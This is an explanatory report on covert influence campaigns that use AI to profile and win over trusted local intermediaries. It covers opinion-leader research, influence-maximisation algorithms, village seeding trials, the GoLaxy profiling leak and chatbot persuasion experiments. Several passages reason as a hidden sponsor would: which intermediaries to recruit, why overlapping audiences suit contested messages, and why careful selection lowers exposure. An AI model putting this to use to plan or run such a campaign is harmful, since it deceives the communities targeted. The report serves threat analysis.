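# AI influence campaigns that work through trusted local intermediaries

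## What the threat is, and the two-step theory behind it

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. The best-known operations addressed the public directly through large numbers of fake social media accounts. Others target people a community already trusts, such as its clergy, doctors, teachers, local officials and local journalists. The sponsor, meaning whoever directs the campaign, persuades, pays or deceives a few hundred of these intermediaries and relies on them to spread the message to everyone else. For example, Moldovan Orthodox priests came home from paid trips to Russia and began warning their followers against the European Union. AI matters here because a language model can deal with several hundred people individually, each with a different history and different doubts, much faster than human staff can.

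### The threat model

In such a campaign, the sponsor first chooses intermediaries who have a real audience, then wins them over by argument, by money and favours, or by posing as someone else. The intermediaries relay the message in their own voice, for example in a sermon or a medical consultation. Throughout, the sponsor stays hidden from the audience, and often from the intermediaries too. Intermediaries are called witting or unwitting depending on whether they know that a hidden sponsor is using them.

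A campaign's yield is roughly the product of its results at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sponsor approaches 300 people and wins over 10% of them, that each of those 30 has 200 listeners, and that the message changes the minds of 2% of the listeners. The campaign has then changed 120 people's minds. Doubling the success rate at any step doubles the total, and complete failure at any step reduces it to zero.

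The sponsor may be a state, a party or a company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports misuse of language models by suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions, commercial spyware vendors, criminals and politically motivated individuals, in cases ranging from hacking to influence operations. An AI system acting on its own goals could in principle also be a sponsor, though this remains hypothetical.

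The threat differs from ordinary persuasion because it relies on concealment or deception. A health ministry that asks imams to recommend a vaccine also chooses and wins over intermediaries, as does a trade association that lobbies mayors. But the imam knows who is asking, his congregation can find out, and both can discount the advice accordingly. Without that knowledge, the congregation gives a stranger the trust it meant for the imam. Because both kinds of campaign work through intermediaries, trials of open ones give researchers some indication of how well a covert one would work.

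The message can be true. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes at least 55 accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, ran as news feeds, most posing as services for a particular American city. They posted almost nothing but real stories from genuine local outlets. The agency lied about who ran the accounts, and it picked stories that made the world seem dangerous far more often than those outlets did.

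Linvill and Warren model influence campaigns as a contest over prominence. Each idea on a topic has a strength, and its prominence is its share of the total strength: z<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>N</sub>). An operator can promote an idea by strengthening it or by weakening its rivals. The operator pays for quantity, such as simple bots and reused text, and for quality, such as original media. The model assumes that returns diminish more slowly for quality than for quantity, so an operator who wants a great deal of influence should spend more on quality. By this reasoning, a respected local doctor is a high-quality input that is worth the expense only when the stakes are high. If AI lowers that expense, using such a person could be worthwhile even when the stakes are lower.

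Investigators often grade how far an operation has spread with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a specialist in online influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its first community.
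3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream outlets repeat it.
5. A celebrity amplifies it.
6. It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it persuades people, and it fits campaigns that begin online. Three hundred sermons could shift opinion in a district even if the sponsor's own posts stayed in the first category.

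### The studies in Erie County and Decatur

The case for working through intermediaries goes back to the two-step flow hypothesis of the 1940s. According to this hypothesis, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. An opinion leader is someone, such as a priest or a well-read neighbour, whose views others in their circle seek out or follow.

The two-step theory surprised the researchers who proposed it. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues set out to learn how voters in Erie County, Ohio, decided between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, interviewers called at every fourth house in May, and the researchers drew four matched samples of 600 from some 3,000 people. They interviewed one sample, the main panel, seven times between May and November. They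 interviewed the other three only once more each, to check whether repeated questioning was changing people's behaviour, and found that it had little effect. The repeated interviews let the researchers detect changes of mind soon after they happened.

Few voters changed their minds. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student and later his co-author, recalled in a late lecture that those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers (Katz, 2022, *His Master's Voice*). Herrero (2025), in *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow*, found a 1943 memorandum in which Helen Schneider, a graduate student, reported that most voters who gave any reason for their decision said someone had persuaded them. The researchers suspected that these persuaders followed the campaign in the media more closely than the people they persuaded, and *The People's Choice* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, first published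 in 1944) offered the two-step flow as an explanation. It was still a guess, because the evidence came from only one side of each conversation.

In the summer of 1945, interviewers for the second study questioned more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They asked each woman whether she had recently changed her habits or opinions and who had influenced her, then looked for that person to hear the other side. Katz and Lazarsfeld, in *Personal Influence* (1955), reported that leadership depended on the subject. Young women led older women in fashion, husbands led wives in politics, and a leader in one area had no special influence in the others. In an internal memorandum that Herrero recovered, Schneider and a colleague, Jeanette Green, argued more bluntly that a husband did not need the qualities of an opinion leader, because many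 of the women accepted his authority as head of the house. Some influence therefore comes with a position, which is relevant to a sponsor considering clergy and officials as intermediaries.

*The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (Katz, 1957) judged the hypothesis largely corroborated and considerably refined. The refinements have held up better than the simple two-step formula. Opinion leaders pay more attention to the media than the people around them, but most of them get their opinions mainly from other people. Katz also tied leaders' influence to the values they embody, what they know, and whom they know.

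Companies took an early commercial interest in this research. The magazine publisher Macfadden Publications commissioned the Decatur study, and *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) describes how Lazarsfeld's bureau applied one set of findings about media and personal influence to very different settings. The drug company Pfizer then invited the group to study how doctors take up new medicines. Katz, James Coleman and Herbert Menzel interviewed doctors in four Midwestern towns, asked them to name their closest colleagues, and searched pharmacy records for each doctor's first prescription of a new antibiotic. The doctors whom colleagues named most often adopted it earliest, and connected doctors adopted it closer together in time than chance would predict. Doctors first heard about the drug from salesmen, then heard colleagues' opinions, and finally found confirmation in journal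 articles.

That result was weakened considerably in 2001, when Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data with new figures on the drug companies' advertising and the apparent contagion between colleagues disappeared. Doctors who adopt a drug together may be influencing one another, or they may all be responding to the same marketing. Anyone who tries to measure a covert campaign from the outside will have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart.

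### How researchers identify opinion leaders

The simplest method is self-report, which means asking people whether others come to them for advice. The Erie County study relied heavily on it. But people misremember and flatter themselves, and in the Decatur interviews the two parties to a conversation often gave different accounts of it. Among people whom someone else had named as an influence, 71% agreed that they had given advice on shopping and 61% on fashion, but only 37% on public affairs. Among those named as recipients of influence, 57% agreed for shopping, 56% for fashion and 38% for public affairs. Self-report is therefore weakest on public affairs, the area of most interest to a covert sponsor.

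Nomination by others avoids the vanity but has other problems. When asked about general reputation, people tend to name prestigious figures, including some who never influenced them. Katz and Lazarsfeld asked about particular incidents instead, which relies heavily on memory. Mapping a whole network also requires questioning everyone in it, which is possible with fifty doctors in a town but not with a representative national sample, whose members have mostly never met. Katz remarked much later that it had become "outrageous" to assume respondents would hand over the names and addresses of the people they talked to.

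A third way to identify opinion leaders is to observe people. After the Erie County fieldwork, the interviewers wrote profiles of 132 people who seemed to be opinion leaders, noting whether each was aggressive and whether each was convincing. They accepted 53. Their reasoning, which Herrero quotes, was very informal. One man qualified as a possible leader because he "seemed quite dependable to me". Counting online followers or shares looks more objective but records only attention, and a resident may follow the mayor's page mainly to complain.

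### Objections to the theory

News often influences people without an intermediary. Even in Decatur, 58% of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the woman could remember. Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, argued that this figure alone discredits the two-step flow as a theory of politics, and that Katz and Lazarsfeld kept the theory only by lumping politics together with shopping and hairstyles. Joseph Klapper, another of Lazarsfeld's students, conceded that the media can work on people directly when a subject is new. His example was Fidel Castro's rise to power, when Americans had no opinion of Castro to defend and opinion leaders were not yet ready to lead.

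Defenders of the theory replied with a narrower claim, that personal contacts pass on influence rather than information. A person can hear the news on the radio and still ask a friend what to make of it. This is fair, and people surely forget some of the conversations that affected them. But in the Decatur figures, personal contact accounts for a minority of the changes in political opinion, so a sponsor has little reason to think that intermediaries can replace the media.

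Katz also found that leaders listen to other leaders, so two steps are too few, and the person a sponsor wins over may be a link in the middle of a chain. He accepted this in his late lecture, along with several other revisions to the theory: some people belong to no network, leaders and followers often trade places, and influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors. The last point raises doubts about a plan to recruit mayors and bishops, as does Katz's observation that influential people can also lead the resistance to a change. Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds went further than Katz and used simulations to question whether influential people cause large cascades at all.

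Gitlin's broader complaint was that the researchers counted only a change of mind within a couple of months as power, and so missed every opinion that the media had helped to keep in place. They took the news agenda as given and asked who passed it on. Gitlin compared this to studying the effect of streets on death rates during a flood, when the streets only carry the water. He added that the fieldwork was done before television became widespread, and that television might well have a more direct effect than radio or print.

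Katz (1987), in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, answered that opinion leaders are active gatekeepers and interpreters, and that advertisers and politicians find them much harder to reach than the mass media. Gitlin has the stronger argument about the data, because they cannot show who set the agenda in the first place. Katz seems right about the leaders, since a priest, for example, can soften a message, mock it or leave it out. His remark about access deserves more attention than it has had, because AI might reduce the work of approaching several hundred people individually. That would weaken one of the old protections against this kind of campaign.

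Bennett and Manheim (2006) made the most direct challenge in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, arguing that public communication in the United States had moved from a two-step to a one-step flow, in which senders refine messages and target them directly at individuals. They attributed the shift equally to technology and social change. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) point out that the two-step model came from a society where many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations, and filtered what they heard through them. Where fewer people belong to such groups, a sponsor has fewer intermediaries to win over and less to gain from each. The argument is probably sound for much of the United States and weaker for a village with one church and one doctor. It also concerns delivery more than trust, since a targeted advertisement reaches its reader directly but still comes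 from a stranger.

### What studies of online networks have found

Intermediaries persisted online. In a 2011 study of Twitter, Shaomei Wu, Jake Hofman, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that almost half of the material that began with media organisations reached the mass of users indirectly, through other users. Most of these intermediaries were ordinary people, though they had more connections and saw more media content than their followers did. They closely resemble the opinion leaders described in the 1940s, but the study tracked how links spread, not whether they persuaded anyone.

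*Getting The Message Out* (2008), a paper on Britain's 2005 general election, argues that earlier research may have underestimated the internet's effect on elections by counting only direct users. That is right if people who read about a campaign online go on to talk about it. Katz was more cautious and called the standing of the two-step hypothesis in the new media "still unclear". He noted that some researchers think trends start with bloggers, celebrities or people scattered at random through a network, while others think trends still start in the headlines and an attentive few pass them on.

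One recent experiment used AI agents in place of people to measure how much of a message survives being passed on. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three language models whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes. Each model had its own file of evidence, and the first also saw ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first model's stance by 0.171, but the shift had shrunk to 0.078 by the third model because each model moved part of the way back towards its own evidence. The reasons in a message influenced later models more than the verdict did. Those models stood 0.097 away from the view they formed on the evidence alone when they received the full message, but only 0.021 away when the reasons were removed.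 A congregation that hears a sermon about a distant treaty usually has no such file of evidence, so the loss could be smaller among people.

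## How a campaign chooses whom to approach

A sponsor with the means to approach 300 people in a region of a million has to decide which 300. Network researchers call this seeding, which means choosing the first people in a network to receive a message so that it spreads from them. Marketers and health ministries face the same decision, so the research on it is extensive. Many of the findings depend on whether a single contact is enough to win a person over. Careful selection helps less than expected if one contact is enough, but if people need to hear the same thing from several sources, it can determine whether the message spreads at all.

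### Two models of spread

In the independent cascade model, each person who adopts an idea gets one chance to persuade each contact who has not. Person v persuades contact w with a fixed probability p<sub>v,w</sub>, regardless of what has happened before. New adopters then try to persuade their own contacts, and the process stops when a round produces no new adopters.

In the linear threshold model, the influence of a person's contacts adds up instead. Person v gives each contact w a weight b<sub>v,w</sub>, and the weights sum to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and v adopts once the combined weight of the contacts who have already adopted reaches v's threshold. If a shopkeeper gives her priest a weight of 0.4 and her doctor 0.3, she adopts with probability 0.4 if only the priest has adopted, and with probability 0.7 if both have.

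*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) posed the seeding problem for both models. If a set of people A starts the process, σ(A) is the expected number of adopters at the end. Influence maximisation means finding the set of k people with the largest σ(A), for a given number k. Checking every set is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to pick ten people from a thousand. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best set.

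Kempe and colleagues used a greedy algorithm. It first chooses the person who raises the expected spread most, then the person who raises it most given the first choice, and so on until it has chosen k people. They estimated each expected spread by simulating the process 10,000 times.

The greedy algorithm's guarantee depends on diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that a person adds at least as much expected reach to a small set of seeds as to a larger set that contains it. To see why this holds in the cascade model, we can flip the coin for every possible attempt in advance and keep only the ties where the attempt would succeed. Each seed then reaches a fixed group of people, and several seeds together reach everyone in at least one of their groups. A new seed adds only the people in its group whom the existing seeds don't reach, and that number can't increase as the set of seeds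 grows. Averaging over all possible coin flips preserves this property.

Let M be the expected spread of the best possible k seeds, and S the spread that the greedy algorithm has achieved so far. Adding all k of the best seeds at once would gain at least M − S. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that much, so at least one of these seeds would add (M − S)/k or more, and the greedy algorithm picks someone at least as good. Each step therefore shrinks the remaining gap to at most (1 − 1/k) of its former size. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup>M, which is at most M/e, or about 37% of M. The greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible spread, less a small allowance for error in the simulations. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the general result in the 1970s, and the 2003 paper showed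 that it applies to influence.

The guarantee assumes that the sponsor knows the whole network and how strongly each person influences every other, which no real sponsor does. It also depends on the thresholds being random. Kempe and colleagues show that if everyone instead adopts at a fixed, known threshold, such as half of their contacts, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP.

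### A worked example with ten people

In a hypothetical group of ten villagers, a priest can influence the choirmaster and four parishioners. The choirmaster can influence the same four parishioners. A teacher can influence three parents, none of whom go to church. No other influence is possible, and each attempt succeeds with probability ½.

If the sponsor wins over only the priest, the choirmaster follows with probability ½. A parishioner stays unmoved only if the priest's attempt fails (½) and the route through the choirmaster also fails (1 − ½ × ½ = ¾). Both fail with probability ½ × ¾ = ⅜, so each parishioner adopts with probability ⅝. The expected spread is 1 + ½ + 4 × ⅝ = 4 people. It would be 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 with the choirmaster alone and 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 with the teacher alone, so the greedy algorithm starts with the priest.

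The teacher is a better next choice than the choirmaster, although he has more contacts than anyone else who is left. Her contacts do not overlap with the priest's, so she adds her full 2.5 and brings the total to 6.5. With the priest and the choirmaster as seeds, each parishioner adopts with probability ¾, and the total is 1 + 1 + 4 × ¾ = 5, only one more than with the priest alone.

| Candidate for second seed | People they can influence directly | Expected spread alone | Gain when added to the priest |
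|---|---|---|---|
| Choirmaster | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Teacher | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One of the three parents | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One of the four parishioners | 0 | 1.0 | 0.375 |

Once the sponsor has the priest, the choirmaster is worth no more than a single parent from across the river.

The same thing happened when Kempe and colleagues tested their greedy algorithm on a larger network of 10,748 physicists, with a tie for each jointly written paper. In the linear threshold model, the algorithm produced about 18% more adopters than picking the physicists with the most ties, and over 40% more than picking those closest on average to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists worked with one another, so recruiting all of them was wasteful. However, Kempe and colleagues simulated the adopters and assumed the strength of each tie rather than measuring it.

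### Whether careful choice pays

When influence spreads easily, choosing carefully helps less. In the physics network, with a 10% chance of success for each joint paper, one sensibly chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Adding other well-connected physicists made almost no difference, because the first seed was likely to reach them anyway. Beyond 12 seeds, people picked at random did better than the best-connected ones, although the greedy choice still did better than both.

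Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi proved in *Just a Few Seeds More* that, for several common models of spread and large classes of random networks, a few more seeds chosen at random can reach more people than the best possible smaller set. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a population belongs to one large group within which a message travels freely. A sponsor who knows the whole network needs to approach only one person in that group. Someone picking five people at random has about a 1% chance (0.4<sup>5</sup>) of missing the group. Mapping the network would save four approaches, but it may take more resources than making them.

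This is good advice for a vaccination campaign. But each additional person a covert sponsor approaches may refuse and tell someone. That risk makes choosing carefully more valuable, even where choosing at random would be better if spread were the only concern.

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, questioned whether influential people matter much. They simulated networks of 10,000 people, each of whom adopted an idea once a large enough share of those who influenced them had done so (18% on average in the main runs). They started each cascade from one person, and compared the size of cascades started by influentials, defined as the 10% who influenced the most others, with the size of those started by average people.

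In Watts and Dodds's simulations, almost anyone could start a large cascade if the network had a critical mass of people who influenced one another and would adopt after a single contact, but nobody could without it. In networks where the average person influenced three others, influentials reached about six directly, yet their cascades were barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds then made influence much more unequal, so that the most influential person reached 119 others instead of 12. When cascades were only just possible, influentials in these networks set off cascades more than ten times the average size, but cascades there were generally less successful. In some tightly grouped networks, influentials started smaller cascades than ordinary people did, because they mostly influenced other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

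These results are weaker evidence against recruiting clergy than they might seem. Watts and Dodds excluded heads of organisations and media figures from their definition of opinion leaders, and they measured chains of influence running through thousands of people. A sponsor who wants 200 parishioners to hear a sermon needs only their priest, who speaks to them directly. The simulations matter more for campaigns that rely on listeners to pass the message on. Sponsors of those campaigns would do better to look for a receptive population first and influential people second.

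Trials in villages have tested seeding. In *The Diffusion of Microfinance* (2013), Abhijit Banerjee, Arun Chandrasekhar, Esther Duflo and Matthew Jackson followed a lender into 43 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, where they had already mapped the social networks. The lender first told people in set positions, such as teachers and shopkeepers, about its loans and asked them to spread the word. More households eventually borrowed where these first contacts were central, meaning well placed to pass news through the whole village. The economists estimated that borrowers were seven times as likely to pass on the news as people who knew about the loans but did not borrow. Once a household knew about the loans, though, having friends who borrowed made it no more likely to borrow. Central people therefore helped by informing more of the village, and the study gives little evidence that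 their example persuaded anyone.

Mapping a village is slow, so the same four economists instead asked residents who was good at spreading news. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019) reports two randomised trials of this method. In 213 Karnataka villages, the researchers told a few people about a free raffle that anyone could enter by phone. Villages produced an average of 11.7 calls when the researchers told people residents had named, 8.1 when they told people chosen at random, and 6.9 when they told village elders. In a trial covering 521 villages in Haryana, monthly child vaccinations were 22% higher where people named by residents received news of the vaccination camps than where randomly chosen people did.

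The elders' result suggests that a sponsor can't assume respected people will spread a message widely. However, the message in these trials was about a raffle, which is pleasant news and easy to repeat, and an elder may think it beneath him to pass on. His standing could matter more on a question such as a treaty or a vaccine's safety, where listeners want to know whom to believe, but the trials did not test this.

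### When one contact is not enough

The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that costly, risky or contested behaviour usually spreads by complex contagion, in which a person needs confirmation from several contacts before joining in. One contact is enough to pass on news of a raffle, but a person may need confirmation from several before joining a strike, because anyone who joins alone risks looking foolish or getting hurt.

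Centola tested the idea in an experiment published in 2010. He placed 1,528 volunteers in online health communities and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". In some communities a person's buddies were also each other's buddies, while in others the ties were random, with the same number per person. About 54% of people in the clustered communities registered for a health forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, because clustering made people more likely to hear from several buddies. Registering for a health forum is hardly controversial, so the result may not apply to politics. A 2011 study of Twitter by Daniel Romero, Brendan Meeder and Jon Kleinberg offers some support for applying it there, since repeated exposure had an unusually large effect on whether people adopted politically controversial hashtags.

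In the village of ten, this reverses the choice of seeds. Suppose everyone now adopts only after two contacts have. The priest and the choirmaster together win all four parishioners, for six adopters in total. The priest and the teacher win nobody, because each listener hears from only one of them. The choirmaster is now the better second seed because his contacts overlap with the priest's, which made him a poor choice before.

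In a 2021 paper, Lori Beaman, Ariel BenYishay, Jeremy Magruder and Ahmed Mobarak compared ways of choosing whom to train in 200 villages in Malawi. They mapped who talked to whom, then trained two farmers per village in pit planting, a way of growing maize in small pits that hold water. In some villages, they chose the pair who would spread the technique best if farmers needed to learn about it from only one contact. In others, they chose the best pair if farmers needed two contacts, or chose farmers by where they lived. In the rest, government extension workers picked the two farmers as usual. Training farmers who were central in the network led to more adoption, and the pattern was consistent with many farmers needing to learn from more than one person. In nearly half of the villages where extension workers chose, the technique had not spread at all after three years.

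This is the best evidence that careful choice can matter, and it limits where the advice to add a few randomly chosen people applies. Two random people in a village rarely share many contacts, so random choice can fail completely where people need to hear a message from more than one contact before they accept it. For a contested message, a sponsor would have reason to recruit the priest, doctor and head teacher of one town, whose audiences overlap, rather than one person in each of three towns.

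### Turning public text into profiles

All these methods of choosing seeds require knowing who is connected to whom. The Malawi researchers had to survey villages to find out, which a covert sponsor can hardly do without attracting attention. A language model can instead extract each person's role, views and contacts from social media posts, parish newsletters, council minutes and local news. However, the resulting map will give too much prominence to people who write a lot and leave out the village gossip who never posts.

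GoLaxy, a Beijing company, is the best-documented case of large-scale profiling for influence. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what looked like the company's internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he pasted parts of the Mandarin text into a language model to find out what he had. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin and who was sceptical at first. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked the files, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the files are undated, and the dated ones come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023. In September 2025 the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security announced the public release of nearly 400 pages.

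A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places the company in a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion, mainly for domestic clients such as local governments, hospitals and courts. GoLaxy was selling a monitoring system by 2009, when its promotional material used the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk powder as an example. It therefore developed its methods by spotting criticism early in China, and later applied them abroad.

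The files describe how GoLaxy built profiles of individuals from data that included 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The researchers Goldstein and Benson report in their essay *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025) that GoLaxy picked out thousands of participants and thought leaders from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts during the dispute over the 2020 national security law. For Taiwan, it held profiles of more than 5,000 accounts and maps of government institutions showing their political leanings, attitude to China and GPS coordinates.

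It also held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* calls the 117 sitting lawmakers, while The New York Times describes them as current and former members. The Times adds that every representative named in the files was a Republican, though the firm probably collected information on Democrats too. The files also mention 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

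GoLaxy denied nearly all of this. It told The New York Times that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool, had done no work related to Hong Kong or to elections, and was independent of the government. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That statement doesn't rule out holding data on officials, since a firm that gathers everyone's public posts will have theirs without singling them out. After reporters contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website.

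There is no evidence that GoLaxy used its American profiles. The documents do not show how detailed the profiles are or what the company planned to do with them, and former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no GoLaxy influence operation in the United States. A list of members of Congress is also easy to compile because their votes and speeches are public. The Taiwanese maps are more revealing because they cover institutions and their locations.

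The GoLaxy documents do link a list of people to a campaign in Hong Kong. Goldstein and Benson write in The Salt Lake Tribune that the company used fake profiles there to "correct" people whose views it considered mistaken. It was looking for people to contradict rather than intermediaries to recruit, although the same list would serve either purpose. It is unclear how well any of this worked. Ohlberg notes that the documents show GoLaxy short of money and struggling to create fake Facebook accounts, and judges that fully autonomous systems in the industry are still largely in testing. A UAE-linked operation profiled European legislators, so the profiling of politicians is not unique to China.

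Sponsors with access to private data could go further. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses a leak from another Chinese firm, Geedge Networks, which sells equipment for censoring and monitoring internet traffic. The leak revealed a system that combines a person's online traffic, location and social ties in a single profile. It also included research notes on using language models to predict what people labelled "harmful" would do and with whom. The 2024 notes mention a shortage of AI chips and a turn to simpler methods, and Benson and Goldstein caution that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope. A sponsor choosing a priest to approach could tolerate some errors, since a wrong guess about his sympathies would waste one conversation or, at worst, lead to a complaint.

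### Simulations with language-model agents

A sponsor with profiles could then rehearse the campaign by having language models simulate the people profiled and watching how a message spreads among them. Researchers already run similar simulations, though with invented or generic characters.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small language model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked whether it would adopt the claim. For a plausible claim, the chance of adoption reached one half when three expert peers had accepted it, or about nine unreliable ones. They then put 30 such agents in a network. Claims spread further when the ties were clustered than when they were random, as in Centola's experiment, reaching 67% of the agents on average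 compared with 43%. Once all the agents agreed, they still agreed after the researchers removed the pressure that had produced the consensus.

The agreement with Centola is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents' instructions largely determined whether they adopted a claim. Agents instructed to be credulous adopted it after hearing from a single peer, and those instructed to be sceptical never did. The clustering result comes from a persona in between, written to be open to peers but not gullible. Banerjee and Moghaddas themselves cite research showing that clustering helps only where adoption is very rare without reinforcement and very likely with it. Finding out whether a real congregation meets that condition would require studying the congregation.

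A larger study, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), ran 4,400 simulations on follower networks of 18 to 42 real Twitter accounts, with a language model in place of each user. One agent argued for a policy over ten rounds, and in half the runs another agent argued against it. Direct exposure to a persuader predicted a change of stance in the next round, as did posts relayed by other agents, though less strongly. Opinion usually moved toward a lone persuader's position, but when two persuaders opposed each other, it settled close to the view the model held before any discussion.

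The study did not test different choices of seed, because the lone persuader was always the most-followed account. Agents nearer to it in the network also started with views closer to its own, so the effect of the network is hard to separate from the effect of starting views. The agents were also pulled towards the model's own prior opinion, which has no clear counterpart in a town where residents already disagree. The study is more useful as evidence about AI agents, which increasingly read and answer one another's posts, and as a check on measurement methods, because the agents rarely stated the changes of view that the researchers detected by other means.

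Simulations of this kind can therefore expose a flaw in a theory of spread, or suggest that overlapping audiences are worth testing. They cannot predict what share of a parish will follow its priest, because the simulated agents have not known him for years and lose nothing if he is wrong.

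## Winning intermediaries by argument and apparent public demand

Once a sponsor has a list of people to approach, it can try to win them over without paying them or posing as someone they trust. It can argue with them directly, for example by sending a doctor reasons to doubt a vaccine. It can also change their idea of what their community wants, as when a mayor receives several hundred emails against a wind farm in one week. Researchers have tested AI arguments on tens of thousands of members of the public, but there seem to be no published experiments on local councillors, and researchers did not set out to recruit clergy for any of the experiments described here. The closest evidence comes from doctors, American state legislators and a disputed vote in California.

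### How far chatbots move the general public

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with a language model instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions tested, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. These averages do not show how many people switched sides, because many small changes could produce them.

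The instructions and training that a model received mattered more than its size. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques from political campaigning, were less effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a leading commercial model of August 2024. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power for training would add only 1.6 points.

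Giving the model a participant's views, reasons or demographic details helped surprisingly little, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Both results suggest that the profiles described in the previous section add little when composing arguments. A sponsor would still need them to decide whom to approach, and neither team tested the kind of knowledge that a priest's published sermons might provide.

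Argyle and colleagues found no clear persuasive gain from conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The Hackenburg study is larger and is the better guide here. It suggests that a sponsor gets much less from a mass email than from an exchange in which the intermediary writes back.

Persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. The errors came with the large number of claims and don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make things up persuaded no better than one that wasn't. A sponsor who argues this way with a doctor or a planning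 officer therefore risks making a mistake about the subject that person knows best.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots on voters around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The US presidential experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and the chatbot had more effect on people who initially opposed its candidate than on people who already supported that candidate. Arguments that cited facts worked better than talk about personality, although some of the claims were wrong. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the American shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually achieves. That is still well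 below the British average, which is unsurprising because voters already knew both candidates well.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Several teams have since run harder tests. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements and that persuasiveness varied by model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people competing for cash prizes. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Of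 the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Participants read the long replies, but a busy head teacher may not. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. However, even the better-informed participants were online volunteers rather than specialists.

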